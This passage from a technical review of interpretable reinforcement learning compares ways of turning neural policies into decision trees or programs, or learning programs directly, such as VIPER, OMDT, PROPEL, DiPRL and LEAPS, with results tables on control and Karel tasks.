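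The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, is much harder. The tree keeps 96% of the network's return, but it has nearly 4,900 leaves, too many for anyone to read from top to bottom. More recent results also suggest that running robots need very large trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its distilled trees to 1,024 leaves. The trees performed about as well as their networks in most environments but far worse on the half-cheetah and on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, probably because of the limit, according to the paper. On MountainCar, by contrast, the trees never used more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. On LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the tree did much better than its network. The paper suggests that the network may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

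MOËT extends VIPER by training different trees for different regions of the state space and combining their outputs. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it achieves higher fidelity and return than VIPER. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged the difference too small to justify a policy that is harder to interpret.

### Trees for several agents

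Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to tasks in which several agents act at once. The simplest extension, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately while networks control the other agents. This can fail when the trees have to work together. In one task, two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real. An adversary tries to reach the real target but doesn't know which it is. A tree trained alongside a competent network can rely on the network to cover the other target. When both defenders are trees, they may both go to the same one. Milani and colleagues found that both IVIPER defenders relied mainly on the position of the real target.

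MAVIPER, the paper's main method, grows the trees together, one level at a time. At each step it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do, and it drops training examples in which too few agents would act correctly. It still weights each state by what an agent would lose by acting in the worst way, but it averages that loss over the actions the other agents might take, whereas IVIPER assumes they act as the networks would. With these changes, each defender most often concentrated on a different target.

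Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three simulated environments with episodes of 25 steps, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. With trees of depth four, the success rate against a range of opponents was 0.33 for IVIPER's defenders and 0.77 for MAVIPER's. Removing either the prediction step or the new weights made the defenders worse. When a single MAVIPER tree of depth six replaced one network in a team, the team kept more than 75% of its performance in all three environments. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies the same kind of imitation to traffic signals, with a separate tree for each junction.

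### Whether a better tree of the same size exists

VIPER looks for a small tree that resembles a good policy, which may not be the best-performing tree of that size. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but representing it takes a tree of depth four. A tree of depth two can reach the exit in 13.3 steps by a different route that avoids an awkward staircase of walls. A learner limited to depth two would therefore aim for the wrong route if it tried to copy the best policy.

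Vos and Verwer measured how much this matters in their 2023 paper, with a method called OMDT that searches directly for the tree with the highest return. Let x(s, a) be the number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and let r(s, a) be the average reward for doing so. The policy's return is then

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

OMDT maximises this sum under two sets of constraints. The first keeps the visits consistent with how the environment moves between states, and the second makes the actions follow a tree with one comparison per node and one action per leaf. A commercial solver then searches for the best solution and calculates an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve. If a solution reaches this limit, its tree is provably optimal.

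The OMDT paper compares OMDT with VIPER on 13 small environments, using trees of depth three, a two-hour limit and three runs each. VIPER's oracle was an exactly optimal policy, so any shortfall in VIPER's scores isn't due to a poor oracle. The table gives some of the scores, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible policy of any size.

| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
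| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network repair, second version | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT scored higher than VIPER in eight of the 13 environments, lower in two, and the same in three. Vos and Verwer count the ties as wins, so they report that OMDT won in 11. The solver proved OMDT's tree optimal in seven environments, so better trees may exist in the other six.

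Two of VIPER's failures have clear causes. Frozen lake is a grid of slippery squares with holes in it. On the largest grid, VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves for an area on the right that the oracle often crosses but the tree never reaches, which leaves too few for avoiding the holes on its own route. OMDT found a tree of the same size that scores 0.68, so the representation gap there is at most 0.32, and most of VIPER's loss of 0.81 must come from how it chose its tree. In XOR, the right action depends on two readings together, and neither is informative alone. An algorithm like CART picks one comparison at a time, so its selection rule doesn't favor the right first one.

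VIPER is still much easier to apply. OMDT needs a finite list of states and the exact probability of every transition, while VIPER needs only a simulator and a trained oracle. OMDT also becomes slow as the number of states grows. On noughts and crosses, VIPER took about 21 seconds to find a better tree than OMDT found in two hours.

Direct training with only a simulator has produced results closer to VIPER's. Vos and Verwer's DTPO (2024) starts with a single leaf, plays 10,000 steps, and calculates how to change each action's probability to raise the return. It then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities and keeps it if it is better. A neural network helps estimate how good each action was, but the tree never copies a neural policy. With trees limited to 16 leaves, DTPO scored 494 on a longer version of the cart-pole and VIPER scored 367. VIPER's oracle had scored only 306, so much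 of the difference probably comes from the oracle. On the pendulum, where the oracle was good, VIPER scored −207 and DTPO scored −628. Vos and Verwer call DTPO competitive with VIPER across the 17 environments they tested, but don't claim that it is better.

Work from 2025 has concentrated on making direct search faster, and it compares its results with OMDT's instead of VIPER's. The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues searches through groups of policies. It first computes the best policy in a group, which is easy if the policy doesn't have to be a small tree. If that policy scores no higher than the best small tree found so far, the method discards the whole group. Otherwise, it checks whether a small tree can represent the policy, and splits the group if not. With a 20-minute limit, it matched OMDT on most of the ten smaller models, and OMDT never beat it on the 11 larger ones. It can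 also shrink an existing tree, section by section. On a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree that exactly copied an optimal policy from 236 comparisons to 22, which reduced the return by less than 1%.

SPOT, the method that produced the tiger's tree, had more mixed results. Xiong and colleagues tested it on nine models, with trees of depth three and a one-hour limit. It scored higher than OMDT on five and lower on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it scored higher on five, tied on one and scored lower on three. Its largest gain was on a model of a communications protocol, where the return rose from 0.05 to 0.64.

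## How much performance is lost in the copy, and can joint training recover it?

The loss from copying a network varies widely. The half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its network's return, but the NDPS program took 45% longer than its network to complete a lap of the Aalborg track. Neither figure shows whether the language could not express a better program or the search failed to find one, and these problems need different remedies.

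### Two parts of the loss

Let N be the oracle, e the program that the search found, and e* the best program in the policy language. The lost return is then

R(N) − R(e) = [R(N) − R(e*)] + [R(e*) − R(e)]

The representation gap is the return lost between the oracle N and the best program e*, because no program in the language can do what the oracle does. If the search didn't find e* and returned a worse program e, the further loss is the search gap.

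Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network scores 100, the best program in the language scores 90, and the program the search finds scores 70. The total loss is 30, made up of a representation gap of 10 and a search gap of 20. A richer language can reduce the representation gap, but it also gives the search more programs to consider. The best program's score might rise to 97 while the score of the program found drops to 65. A better search, or a more suitable oracle to imitate, reduces only the search gap.

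Researchers can usually measure how well the network and the program they found perform, but not how well the best possible program in the language would perform. Exact solvers such as OMDT can find that program only for small environments. In larger ones, finding a better program in the same language puts bounds on both gaps. If a new method found a program that scored 80, the search gap in the example would be at least 10 and the representation gap at most 20. The representation gap can be negative because trained networks are seldom optimal, as with the LunarLander tree that outperformed its network.

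A search gap can arise because the search stops too early or because it optimizes for the wrong target. The slippery maze illustrated the second problem, which Xiong and colleagues call an imitation gap. A fixed oracle can't correct this gap because its training ended before the copying began.

### Training the network and the program together

The PROPEL method (Verma et al., 2019) lets the program influence the oracle. It starts with a program π and alternates between two steps.

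The update step adds a neural correction f to the program. In state s, the combined policy takes the action

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where λ is a small constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights to improve the combined policy, while the program stays fixed. The projection step turns the combined policy back into a program. It uses h as the oracle in DAgger, with a synthesiser like that of NDPS or VIPER, and the resulting program starts the next round.

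Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program sets the accelerator to 0.30 in some state, the network's output is 0.50 and λ is 0.2. The combined policy sets the accelerator to 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.40. If this improves the return, the next program learns to set it to about 0.40 in similar states, and the next correction starts from that setting.

PROPEL uses reward to update only the network, which avoids the difficulty of training a program directly from reward. Since the combined policy never moves far from the current program, a new program should be able to copy it fairly closely. NDPS and VIPER correspond to a single projection from a finished network. But PROPEL can reduce only the search gap, because its final policy is still a program in the same language.

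### What the regret bound covers

Verma and colleagues give a bound on PROPEL's regret, which is how much worse its programs are than the best program in the language. They measure performance by expected cost J, so lower is better. If T rounds produce the programs π₁ to π_T, and π* is the best program, then

E[(1/T) Σ J(πₜ)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

The average extra cost is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. In that expression, σ measures the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, β is the systematic error in that direction, and ε is the error in projecting the combined policy back into a program. With σ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 0.141 after 100 rounds and 0.1005 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. More rounds soon stop helping, and only a more accurate projection can reduce the bound further. But the projection errors do not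 accumulate from round to round.

The bound is relative to the best program, so it covers the search gap but not the representation gap. It also depends on two convexity assumptions. One is that blending two policies' actions never gives a higher cost than the average of their separate costs. Driving can easily violate this. If one policy swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, their average drives straight into it.

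The other assumption is that a blend of two programs is itself in the set of allowed policies. The average of two short programs is seldom another short program. Verma and colleagues meet this assumption by allowing randomised policies, which choose between programs by chance, but PROPEL deploys a single program. Randomising also doesn't make the cost of blended actions convex, which remains a separate assumption. The bound therefore gives a reason to alternate the two steps, but doesn't guarantee anything about the programs that drive the car.

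### Results on five tracks

When Verma and colleagues retested NDPS in the 25-seed racing experiment, they also tested PROPEL and VIPER. Each driver attempted a three-lap race, and its best lap counted. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of seeds that crashed. A crash counts as an infinitely long lap, so an entry of "crash" means that more than half the seeds failed to finish a lap.

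| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set controller | 312.9 (0%) | 322.6 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 340.3 (0%) | 402.9 (0%) |
| Neural network | 78.8 (24%) | 89.7 (28%) | 101.1 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108.3 (24%) | 126.8 (28%) | 163.3 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 (24%) | 87.5 (28%) | 110.6 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
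| PROPEL program | 93.7 (4%) | 119.2 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 124.6 (16%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) | 236.0 (36%) |

On G-Track, the NDPS program's lap was 29.4 seconds longer than the network's. The PROPEL program, written in a similar language, recovered 14.6 of those seconds, which suggests that the search gap accounted for at least about half the loss. The same calculation gives about a fifth on E-Road and a quarter on Aalborg. These shares are rough because fewer crashes lower the median lap time even if the car drives no faster, and on G-Track NDPS crashed with six seeds and PROPEL with one.

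The PROPEL trees were faster than the networks on G-Track and E-Road, so VIPER's weaker result on G-Track was not due to representing the policy as a tree. On the two hardest tracks, every method with a fixed oracle crashed with most seeds, while the PROPEL programs crashed with only 16% of seeds.

### The hand-written start

PROPEL had an advantage over the other methods because it started from the hand-set PID controller in the top row of the table, which was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, both the programs and the trees crashed with 68% of seeds on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as the networks. On Aalborg, the trees crashed with 56% of seeds and the programs with 48%. The programs that finished on the three easier tracks were about as fast as before, with median laps of 97.8, 108.1 and 140.5 seconds.

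PROPEL's ability to finish the hardest tracks therefore seems to come mainly from the hand-written controller. Joint training made that controller faster, cutting its median lap on Ruudskogen from 340 seconds to 125, but also led to some crashes.

Two simpler tasks give better evidence for joint training, because their starting controllers were poor. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the starting controller scored 0.6, the NDPS program 67.0, the PROPEL program 95.6 and the network 97.2. On the pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, the same four scored −875.5, −435.7, −187.7 and −132.7. PROPEL recovered about 95% of the performance NDPS lost relative to the network on MountainCar, and about 82% on the pendulum.

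It is less certain how much of that loss was inherent in NDPS. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) reports a score of −146.7 for NDPS on the pendulum, better than the PROPEL program's. Orfanos and Lelis used a different policy language, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they left PROPEL out of their experiments because earlier work had found that NDPS did better on this kind of task. PROPEL's advantage over NDPS may therefore depend on the policy language and the tuning.

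### Adapting the teacher to a state machine

Some tasks require a policy to repeat a manoeuvre until a condition holds. A state machine can record which part of the manoeuvre is under way, which a decision tree can't do. It has a small set of modes, each with a simple rule for acting, and conditions for switching between them. For example, a car leaving a tight parking space can alternate between a forward mode and a reverse mode. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) trains state machines whose rules and conditions are short programs.

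Memory enlarges the language, which can reduce the representation gap, but it makes the search harder. Recorded states and actions don't show which mode the machine should have been in, so the learner has to infer the modes from whole runs. Inala and colleagues tried optimising the state machine directly with numerical methods. This approach performed poorly even on the training tasks, because the search got stuck on solutions that no small change could improve.

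Their alternative is a teacher that adapts to its student. The teacher is a collection of runs, one for each of several starting states, rather than a neural network. Each run applies a fixed sequence of simple rules, each for a fixed time, such as steering left for a second and then reversing for two. These sequences have no loops or switching conditions, which makes them much easier to optimise than a state machine.

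For a starting state x₀, the teacher's run τ is the one that maximises

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x₀)

where R(τ) is the run's reward, p is the probability that the current state machine π would produce that run, and λ sets the importance of reward. (During training, the machine's constants vary randomly, so it can produce many different runs.) Suppose one run has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another has a reward of −0.1 and a probability of 1 in 10. If λ is 10, the totals are about −6.9 and −3.3, so the teacher takes the second run, which is slightly worse but much easier for the machine to reproduce. If λ is 100, the totals are −6.9 and −12.3, and the teacher takes the first. These figures are invented.

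The student step then finds the state machine most likely to produce the teacher's runs. It estimates which mode each segment of a run belongs to, fits the rules and switching conditions to that assignment, and repeats both steps. The new machine changes the probabilities in the teacher's objective, so the teacher optimises its runs again.

Inala and colleagues show two rounds of joint training from two starting states. The teacher's runs earned a reward of 0, the highest possible, in both rounds. Between the first round and the second, the student's reward rose from −0.30 to −0.15 for one starting state and from −0.36 to −0.04 for the other. The search gap shrank as the teacher found runs that were just as good but easier for a state machine to follow.

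The method solved all six of the paper's control problems with at most four modes. It suits tasks of that size because the number of ways to connect modes grows exponentially with the number of modes. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) later criticised it in *Program Machine Policy* for struggling to learn diverse and complex behaviours. The teacher also needs equations that describe how the system moves, whereas PROPEL needs only a simulator. Inala and colleagues suggested learning these equations from data when they are unknown, but did not test this.

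### Changing the task so that the network is already a tree

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) avoids the copying step by changing the task so that any policy the network learns is equivalent to a decision tree.

Suppose every sensor reading lies between 0 and 1. The network that chooses the actions receives only a lower and an upper bound for each reading, which start at 0 and 1. Besides ordinary actions, such as pushing a cart, it can choose information-gathering actions, which compare one reading with a threshold and tighten that reading's bounds. If a reading is 0.23, for example, comparing it with 0.5 lowers its upper bound to 0.5. The network then either makes another comparison or takes an ordinary action, which resets all the bounds to 0 and 1. Each comparison carries a small penalty to discourage large trees.

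To extract the tree, a program feeds the network the initial bounds and uses the comparison it outputs as the root. The program then feeds it the bounds that follow from each possible result, and continues until every branch ends in an ordinary action. The tree matches the network exactly, so no performance is lost in the copy. A second network, which estimates returns, receives the full readings during training but is not part of the final policy.

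Topin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road 50 units long. Driving earns one point per unit in the second and third lanes, and 10% less in the first. A pothole appears every one or two units, randomly in the second or third lane, and hitting one loses 5 points. Staying in the first lane earns 45 points and requires no comparisons in the tree. Staying in the second would hit about 17 potholes and score roughly −33. The best policy switches between the second and third lanes to avoid potholes, but it needs a large tree. A small tree that imitates this policy gets many of the lane changes wrong, while one trained under the size limit can use the first lane wherever it has too few comparisons to avoid the potholes. VIPER's small trees, trained by imitation, therefore scored much worse.

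Topin and colleagues designed the road task so that pruning the best large tree wouldn't produce the best small one, which favoured their method. With no depth limit, the best version of their method scored 49.2 and VIPER scored 46.3. On a production-planning task, both methods reached the highest possible score, but VIPER's trees were about six levels deep and theirs were about four.

But learning in the altered task was difficult. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested it on toy problems of classifying 16 points with two features, which a tree of depth two can do perfectly. None of their deep-learning agents found the best tree consistently. A common failure was a tree with no comparisons. Comparisons are penalized from the start and help only when the right sequence follows, so an agent can learn to avoid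 them before it discovers their value.

Kohler and colleagues traced the problem to the networks. When they replaced both networks with exact tables, the algorithm found the best tree every time. When they restored the policy network, it settled on poor solutions within a few iterations. When they restored only the return-estimating network, some runs succeeded but many did not. Topin and colleagues' pothole results are consistent with this. Their best score came from a version that estimates returns by looking up similar past experiences. A version with two networks produced trees about one level deep and scored 45.4, hardly better than never leaving the first lane.

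If each of d features has p possible thresholds and the tree can make M comparisons in a row, a table may need up to (2pd)^M entries. For the racing car's 29 sensors, with one threshold per sensor and six comparisons, that is about 38 billion. Kohler and colleagues prove that a modified algorithm approaches the best result, but only for classification. They leave open the case of control, where the states that lie behind a given set of bounds depend on the policy itself. So although the method removes the loss from copying, the search gap can reappear when the network is trained.

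### Translating a small network exactly

Orfanos and Lelis use an ordinary task and an ordinary network, but keep the network small enough to rewrite as a program. Their method requires ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any given set of active neurons, the network is a linear formula in its inputs, so an oblique decision tree can reproduce it. Each node of the tree tests a weighted sum of all the inputs instead of a single input, and each leaf contains a linear formula.

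Their example has two inputs and three hidden neurons, so the tree makes three tests:

−2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 > 0

0.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.6 > 0

x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 > 0

For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75, so only the last neuron is active. The network multiplies that neuron's output by 1.2 and adds 1.4. The leaf for this combination of active and inactive neurons therefore contains the formula 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5, the same as the network. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network agree for every input.

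The drawback is that the tree can be very large. With n hidden neurons, it has n levels of tests and up to 2ⁿ leaves, which is 64 for six neurons and about 4.3 billion for 32. Some leaves may be unreachable because some combinations of active neurons may be impossible. In the example, the three tests correspond to three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight leaves is unreachable. With a single hidden layer, all 2ⁿ leaves can be reachable only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons.

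Orfanos and Lelis compared networks of six neurons with depth-six programs from VIPER and NDPS. They also trained networks of 32 neurons and pruned the resulting trees by removing every branch the network never used while running in the environment. The table gives average returns for six of their eight tasks.

| Task | VIPER | NDPS | 6 neurons | 32 neurons, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 771 | 3,672 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
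| Hopper | 1,165 | 1,646 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,763 | 3,569 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,875 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 335 | 366 | 271 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −147 | −137 | −142 |

With six neurons, the translated networks clearly beat both imitation methods on the first three tasks, though NDPS did better on the ant. On the half-cheetah, increasing the number of neurons from six to 32 raised the return by nearly half. Translation loses nothing, so the six-neuron program falls short there because its network is small. Limiting the program's size now means limiting the network's size, so reinforcement learning operates within that limit from the start.

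Pruning makes errors possible again. The 32-neuron networks used between about 190 and 5,000 combinations of active neurons in 100 episodes, so pruning removes nearly all of the possible leaves. But the pruned tree is certain to match the network only in states that lead to a remaining branch, and an unfamiliar state might lead to one that was removed.

The translated programs can't contain loops, and someone has to choose the network's size in advance. Very small programs can be easy to read. For MountainCar with continuous actions, a network with one hidden neuron became a program with a single test. Its velocity terms were so large that Orfanos and Lelis could drop the other terms, leaving the rule "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". This rule scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the exact translation, and 90 counts as solving the task. A tree with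 thousands of leaves, each containing a formula over every input, is much harder to follow. Orfanos and Lelis did not test whether people could understand their programs.

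## Can a program be learned without copying a neural policy?

Some researchers leave out the neural oracle and train the program from reward alone. One reason is that the oracle needs extensive training of its own. For one comparison in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) trained each oracle for three million steps before any program could copy it. An oracle may also behave in ways that no program in the policy language can reproduce, which leaves a representation gap.

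A program that copies an oracle can also copy its flaws. Qiu and Zhu trained a network to walk a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", through a maze with three possible goals. The network reached one goal more reliably than the others. A program that copied the network exaggerated this bias, and sometimes steered the robot towards the favoured goal when the target was a different one.

Without an oracle, the learner has to find both the program's structure and its constants from reward. It could train every structure the language allows and keep the best, but a single structure may need millions of steps to train.

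### Blending program structures

Qiu and Zhu avoid this by training all the structures at once, as a mixture. In their policy language, a program is either a controller or a statement of the form "if B then C else E", where E can be another such statement. The condition B tests whether a weighted sum b of the readings is above zero. Hard thresholds like this are difficult to train from reward, as they are in decision trees, so Qiu and Zhu replace the condition with a soft one, which takes the action

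σ(b) × C + (1 − σ(b)) × E

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If b is 2, σ(b) is about 0.88, so the action is 88% of the first branch's and 12% of the second's. A small change in b now makes a small change in the action.

The method also makes the program's structure trainable. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as between a plain controller and another "if", the method gives each option a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The resulting mixture contains every program up to a fixed depth, usually six, and its action is the weighted average of their actions. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts numbers in the direction that raises the return, alternates between the constants and the weights. When the return stops improving, the method keeps only the option with the largest weight at each choice and trains the remaining program's constants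 further.

The search over structures adds surprisingly little to the training needed. On three of four robot tasks, the search and the extra training together took fewer steps than training the chosen structure from scratch. On the maze, they took eight million steps, compared with four million from scratch.

Qiu and Zhu also compared their programs with programs copied from neural policies on eight standard control tasks, averaging three runs. The table gives the returns for five of these tasks.

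| Task | Neural oracle | Copied program (NDPS) | Copied tree (VIPER) | Program trained from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 4,752 | 3,672 | 1,714 | 5,178 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 1,646 | 2,995 | 3,535 |
| Half-cheetah | 14,627 | 3,569 | 2,810 | 10,773 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 4,875 | 3,504 | 5,680 |
| Pendulum | −146 | −146 | −149 | −144 |

The programs trained from reward beat the NDPS programs on all eight tasks, though sometimes by only a point or two. Both used the same language, so at least 7,000 points of NDPS's shortfall on the half-cheetah came from the search rather than the language. However, the NDPS scores match those in Orfanos and Lelis's paper to within rounding, so the two papers probably rely on the same runs and do not independently confirm that NDPS does badly on running robots.

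For the ant maze, the program's branches combine skills, each of which is a neural network that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand. One branch is 95% "walk up" and 5% "walk left", and another is 87% "walk right" and 13% "walk down". A reader can see where the ant will turn, but not how it moves its legs. The program's performance depends heavily on these networks. With them, the ant finished at 10% of its starting distance from the goal, on average. When Qiu and Zhu replaced them with weighted sums of readings, it finished at 87%. The program copied from a neural oracle finished at 33%.

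The programs also keep their soft conditions, so an "if … then … else" statement can blend both branches, and a reader who takes it literally will sometimes predict the wrong action.

### The loss when one program is extracted

Keeping only one program from a mixture can damage a good policy. Suppose a mixture has two structures, with invented weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In some state, the first would set the accelerator to 0.2 and the second to 0.8, so the mixture sets it to 0.44, and training has tuned the rest of the policy to suit that value. Extraction keeps only the first structure, which lowers the setting to 0.2. Further training may not repair the damage if the remaining program has too few branches.

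*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measured this loss by extracting programs from Qiu and Zhu's mixtures and making each condition strictly true or false. In DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the return fell from 0.63 to 0.32, and further training raised it to 0.66. On the ant maze, the return fell from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224.

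Their own method, DiPRL, pushes the mixture towards a single program during training. Its language allows only one chain of "if" statements, so the depth fixes the structure. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the weights on programs of each depth, the entropy of the mixture is

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

The entropy of the weights is zero when one program has all the weight, and largest when the weights are equal. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. DiPRL subtracts a penalty from its objective when the entropy is above a small target. The penalty grows while the entropy is too high and shrinks once it is low enough, so the learner can try several structures before it settles on one. When Hu and colleagues set the target to zero, the DoorKey return fell from 0.95 to 0.61, which they attributed to the mixture settling too early.

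They prove that extraction changes the return by at most

Δ × H / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and Δ is the largest difference in expected return between the deleted and the surviving parts of the mixture. With γ at 0.99 and H at 0.06, the bound is 6Δ, which is too loose to predict the loss on a given task. It does show that the loss disappears as the entropy approaches zero, but only the loss from deleting structures. Hardening the conditions can cause another. In a task where the half-cheetah jumps hurdles, Qiu and Zhu's mixture had almost no entropy left, and its return still fell from 250 to −849 on extraction. DiPRL's program scored 724 on this task, although its penalty doesn't address hardening directly.

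Hu and colleagues ran each method three times with the same training budget. VIPER's oracles were networks trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies.

| Task | Network (PPO) | VIPER tree | Qiu and Zhu's method | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
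| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| Half-cheetah hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant maze | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 |

Copying did better than DiPRL on MountainCar and on Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum swings itself upwards. On the hurdles and the maze, the network had failed, so VIPER had no good policy to copy. The best evidence for dropping the oracle comes from DoorKey and LunarLander, where the networks were good but the copies were poor. Even there, part of the difference may come from the program language, since each DiPRL condition weighs all the readings together, while each node of a VIPER tree tests only one.

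One of DiPRL's programs for the cart-pole has a single condition:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity
   − 6.6 × pole angle − 2.3 × pole velocity > 0
then push left, else push right
```

If the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.82 and the program pushes right, moving the cart back under the pole. The program earns the maximum of 500. The cart-pole programs from the three main runs were deeper, averaging 4.67 levels, so the printed one is simpler than the typical result. Hu and colleagues leave testing the programs on human readers to future work.

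### Learning a map of the space of programs

Mixtures of this kind suit languages without loops, because a loop can't be partly present and a small edit to it can change everything that follows. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, a method that looks for programs with loops by searching a smoother space. LEAPS first learns to represent each program as a vector (a list of numbers), then searches among the vectors.

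The test environment is Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. The robot has five actions and five perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs, without reference to any task, and used 35,000 of them to train an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. Here, one turns a program into a vector and the other turns the vector back into a program.

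LEAPS minimises three losses. The first penalises errors in the rebuilt text. Used alone, it would place programs with similar wording close together even if they behaved differently. Programs can also be worded differently but behave the same, as with "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". The second loss compares the original and rebuilt programs from the same starting state, measuring the share of steps before they first diverge. If one program's actions are move, move, turn left, move and the other's are move, move, turn right, move, the score is 2 out of 4, even though the last actions agree. For the third loss, another network predicts the program's actions from only the vector and the current state of the grid, which encourages the vector to carry information about behaviour.

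LEAPS solves a task with the cross-entropy method. It samples a batch of vectors, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and records their returns. It then moves the centre of its sampling towards the vectors with the highest returns, and repeats. It uses the same autoencoder for every task.

The table gives average returns over five seeds, with 1 as the maximum.

| Task | Network, sees whole grid | Network, same perceptions as LEAPS | VIPER | LEAPS |
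|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Top off markers | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Clean house | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Harvest | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

LEAPS beat the copied trees on five of the six tasks. Much of the advantage comes from its language, which lets the robot climb the stairs by looping through a short routine that a decision tree cannot express. The stairs and maze programs also worked on much larger grids. LEAPS did badly on harvesting because the task needs a longer and more complex program than most of the random ones it trained on. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that LEAPS struggles to find programs that do anything more complex than its training examples.

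### Searching the programs themselves

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, questioned whether the learned space was worth building. A vector's return still depends on running the decoded program, so the search can meet the same abrupt jumps as before. Their alternative is hill climbing, one of the simplest search algorithms, which needs no training. It starts with a random program and creates a set of neighbours, each made by replacing a random part of the program with new code generated from the grammar. It moves to a neighbour with a higher return and repeats the process, stopping when no neighbour is better.

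To keep the comparison close, Carvalho and colleagues drew their replacements from the same probabilities that generated LEAPS's training programs, with the same size limits. They tested on the six Karel tasks above and four harder ones from the paper on HPRL, an extension of LEAPS that composes longer programs. Hill climbing over programs did at least as well as both LEAPS and HPRL on all ten tasks.

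They then ran hill climbing in both spaces to find out whether the space or the algorithm was responsible, and estimated the probability that a search from a random start would reach a given return. Searching the programs was never worse than searching the vectors, and often much better, across a wide range of target returns. Searches among the vectors were more likely to get stuck at points with no better neighbour.

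The result also casts doubt on LEAPS's training objective. Neighbouring programs behaved about as similarly in the original space as in the learned one, so the behavioural losses added little to what the grammar already provided. LEAPS's ablations had shown that these losses helped, but they only compared learned spaces with each other. A better learned space might still be worth training if it excluded enough useless programs or guided the search more directly.

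Karel suits hill climbing because its conditions are ready-made and have no constants to tune. Conditions on speeds or angles need thresholds, so a search has to optimise the numbers in every program structure it tries. The search also uses only the total reward from each run, whereas policy-gradient training uses information from every step.

### Programs that schedule factory jobs

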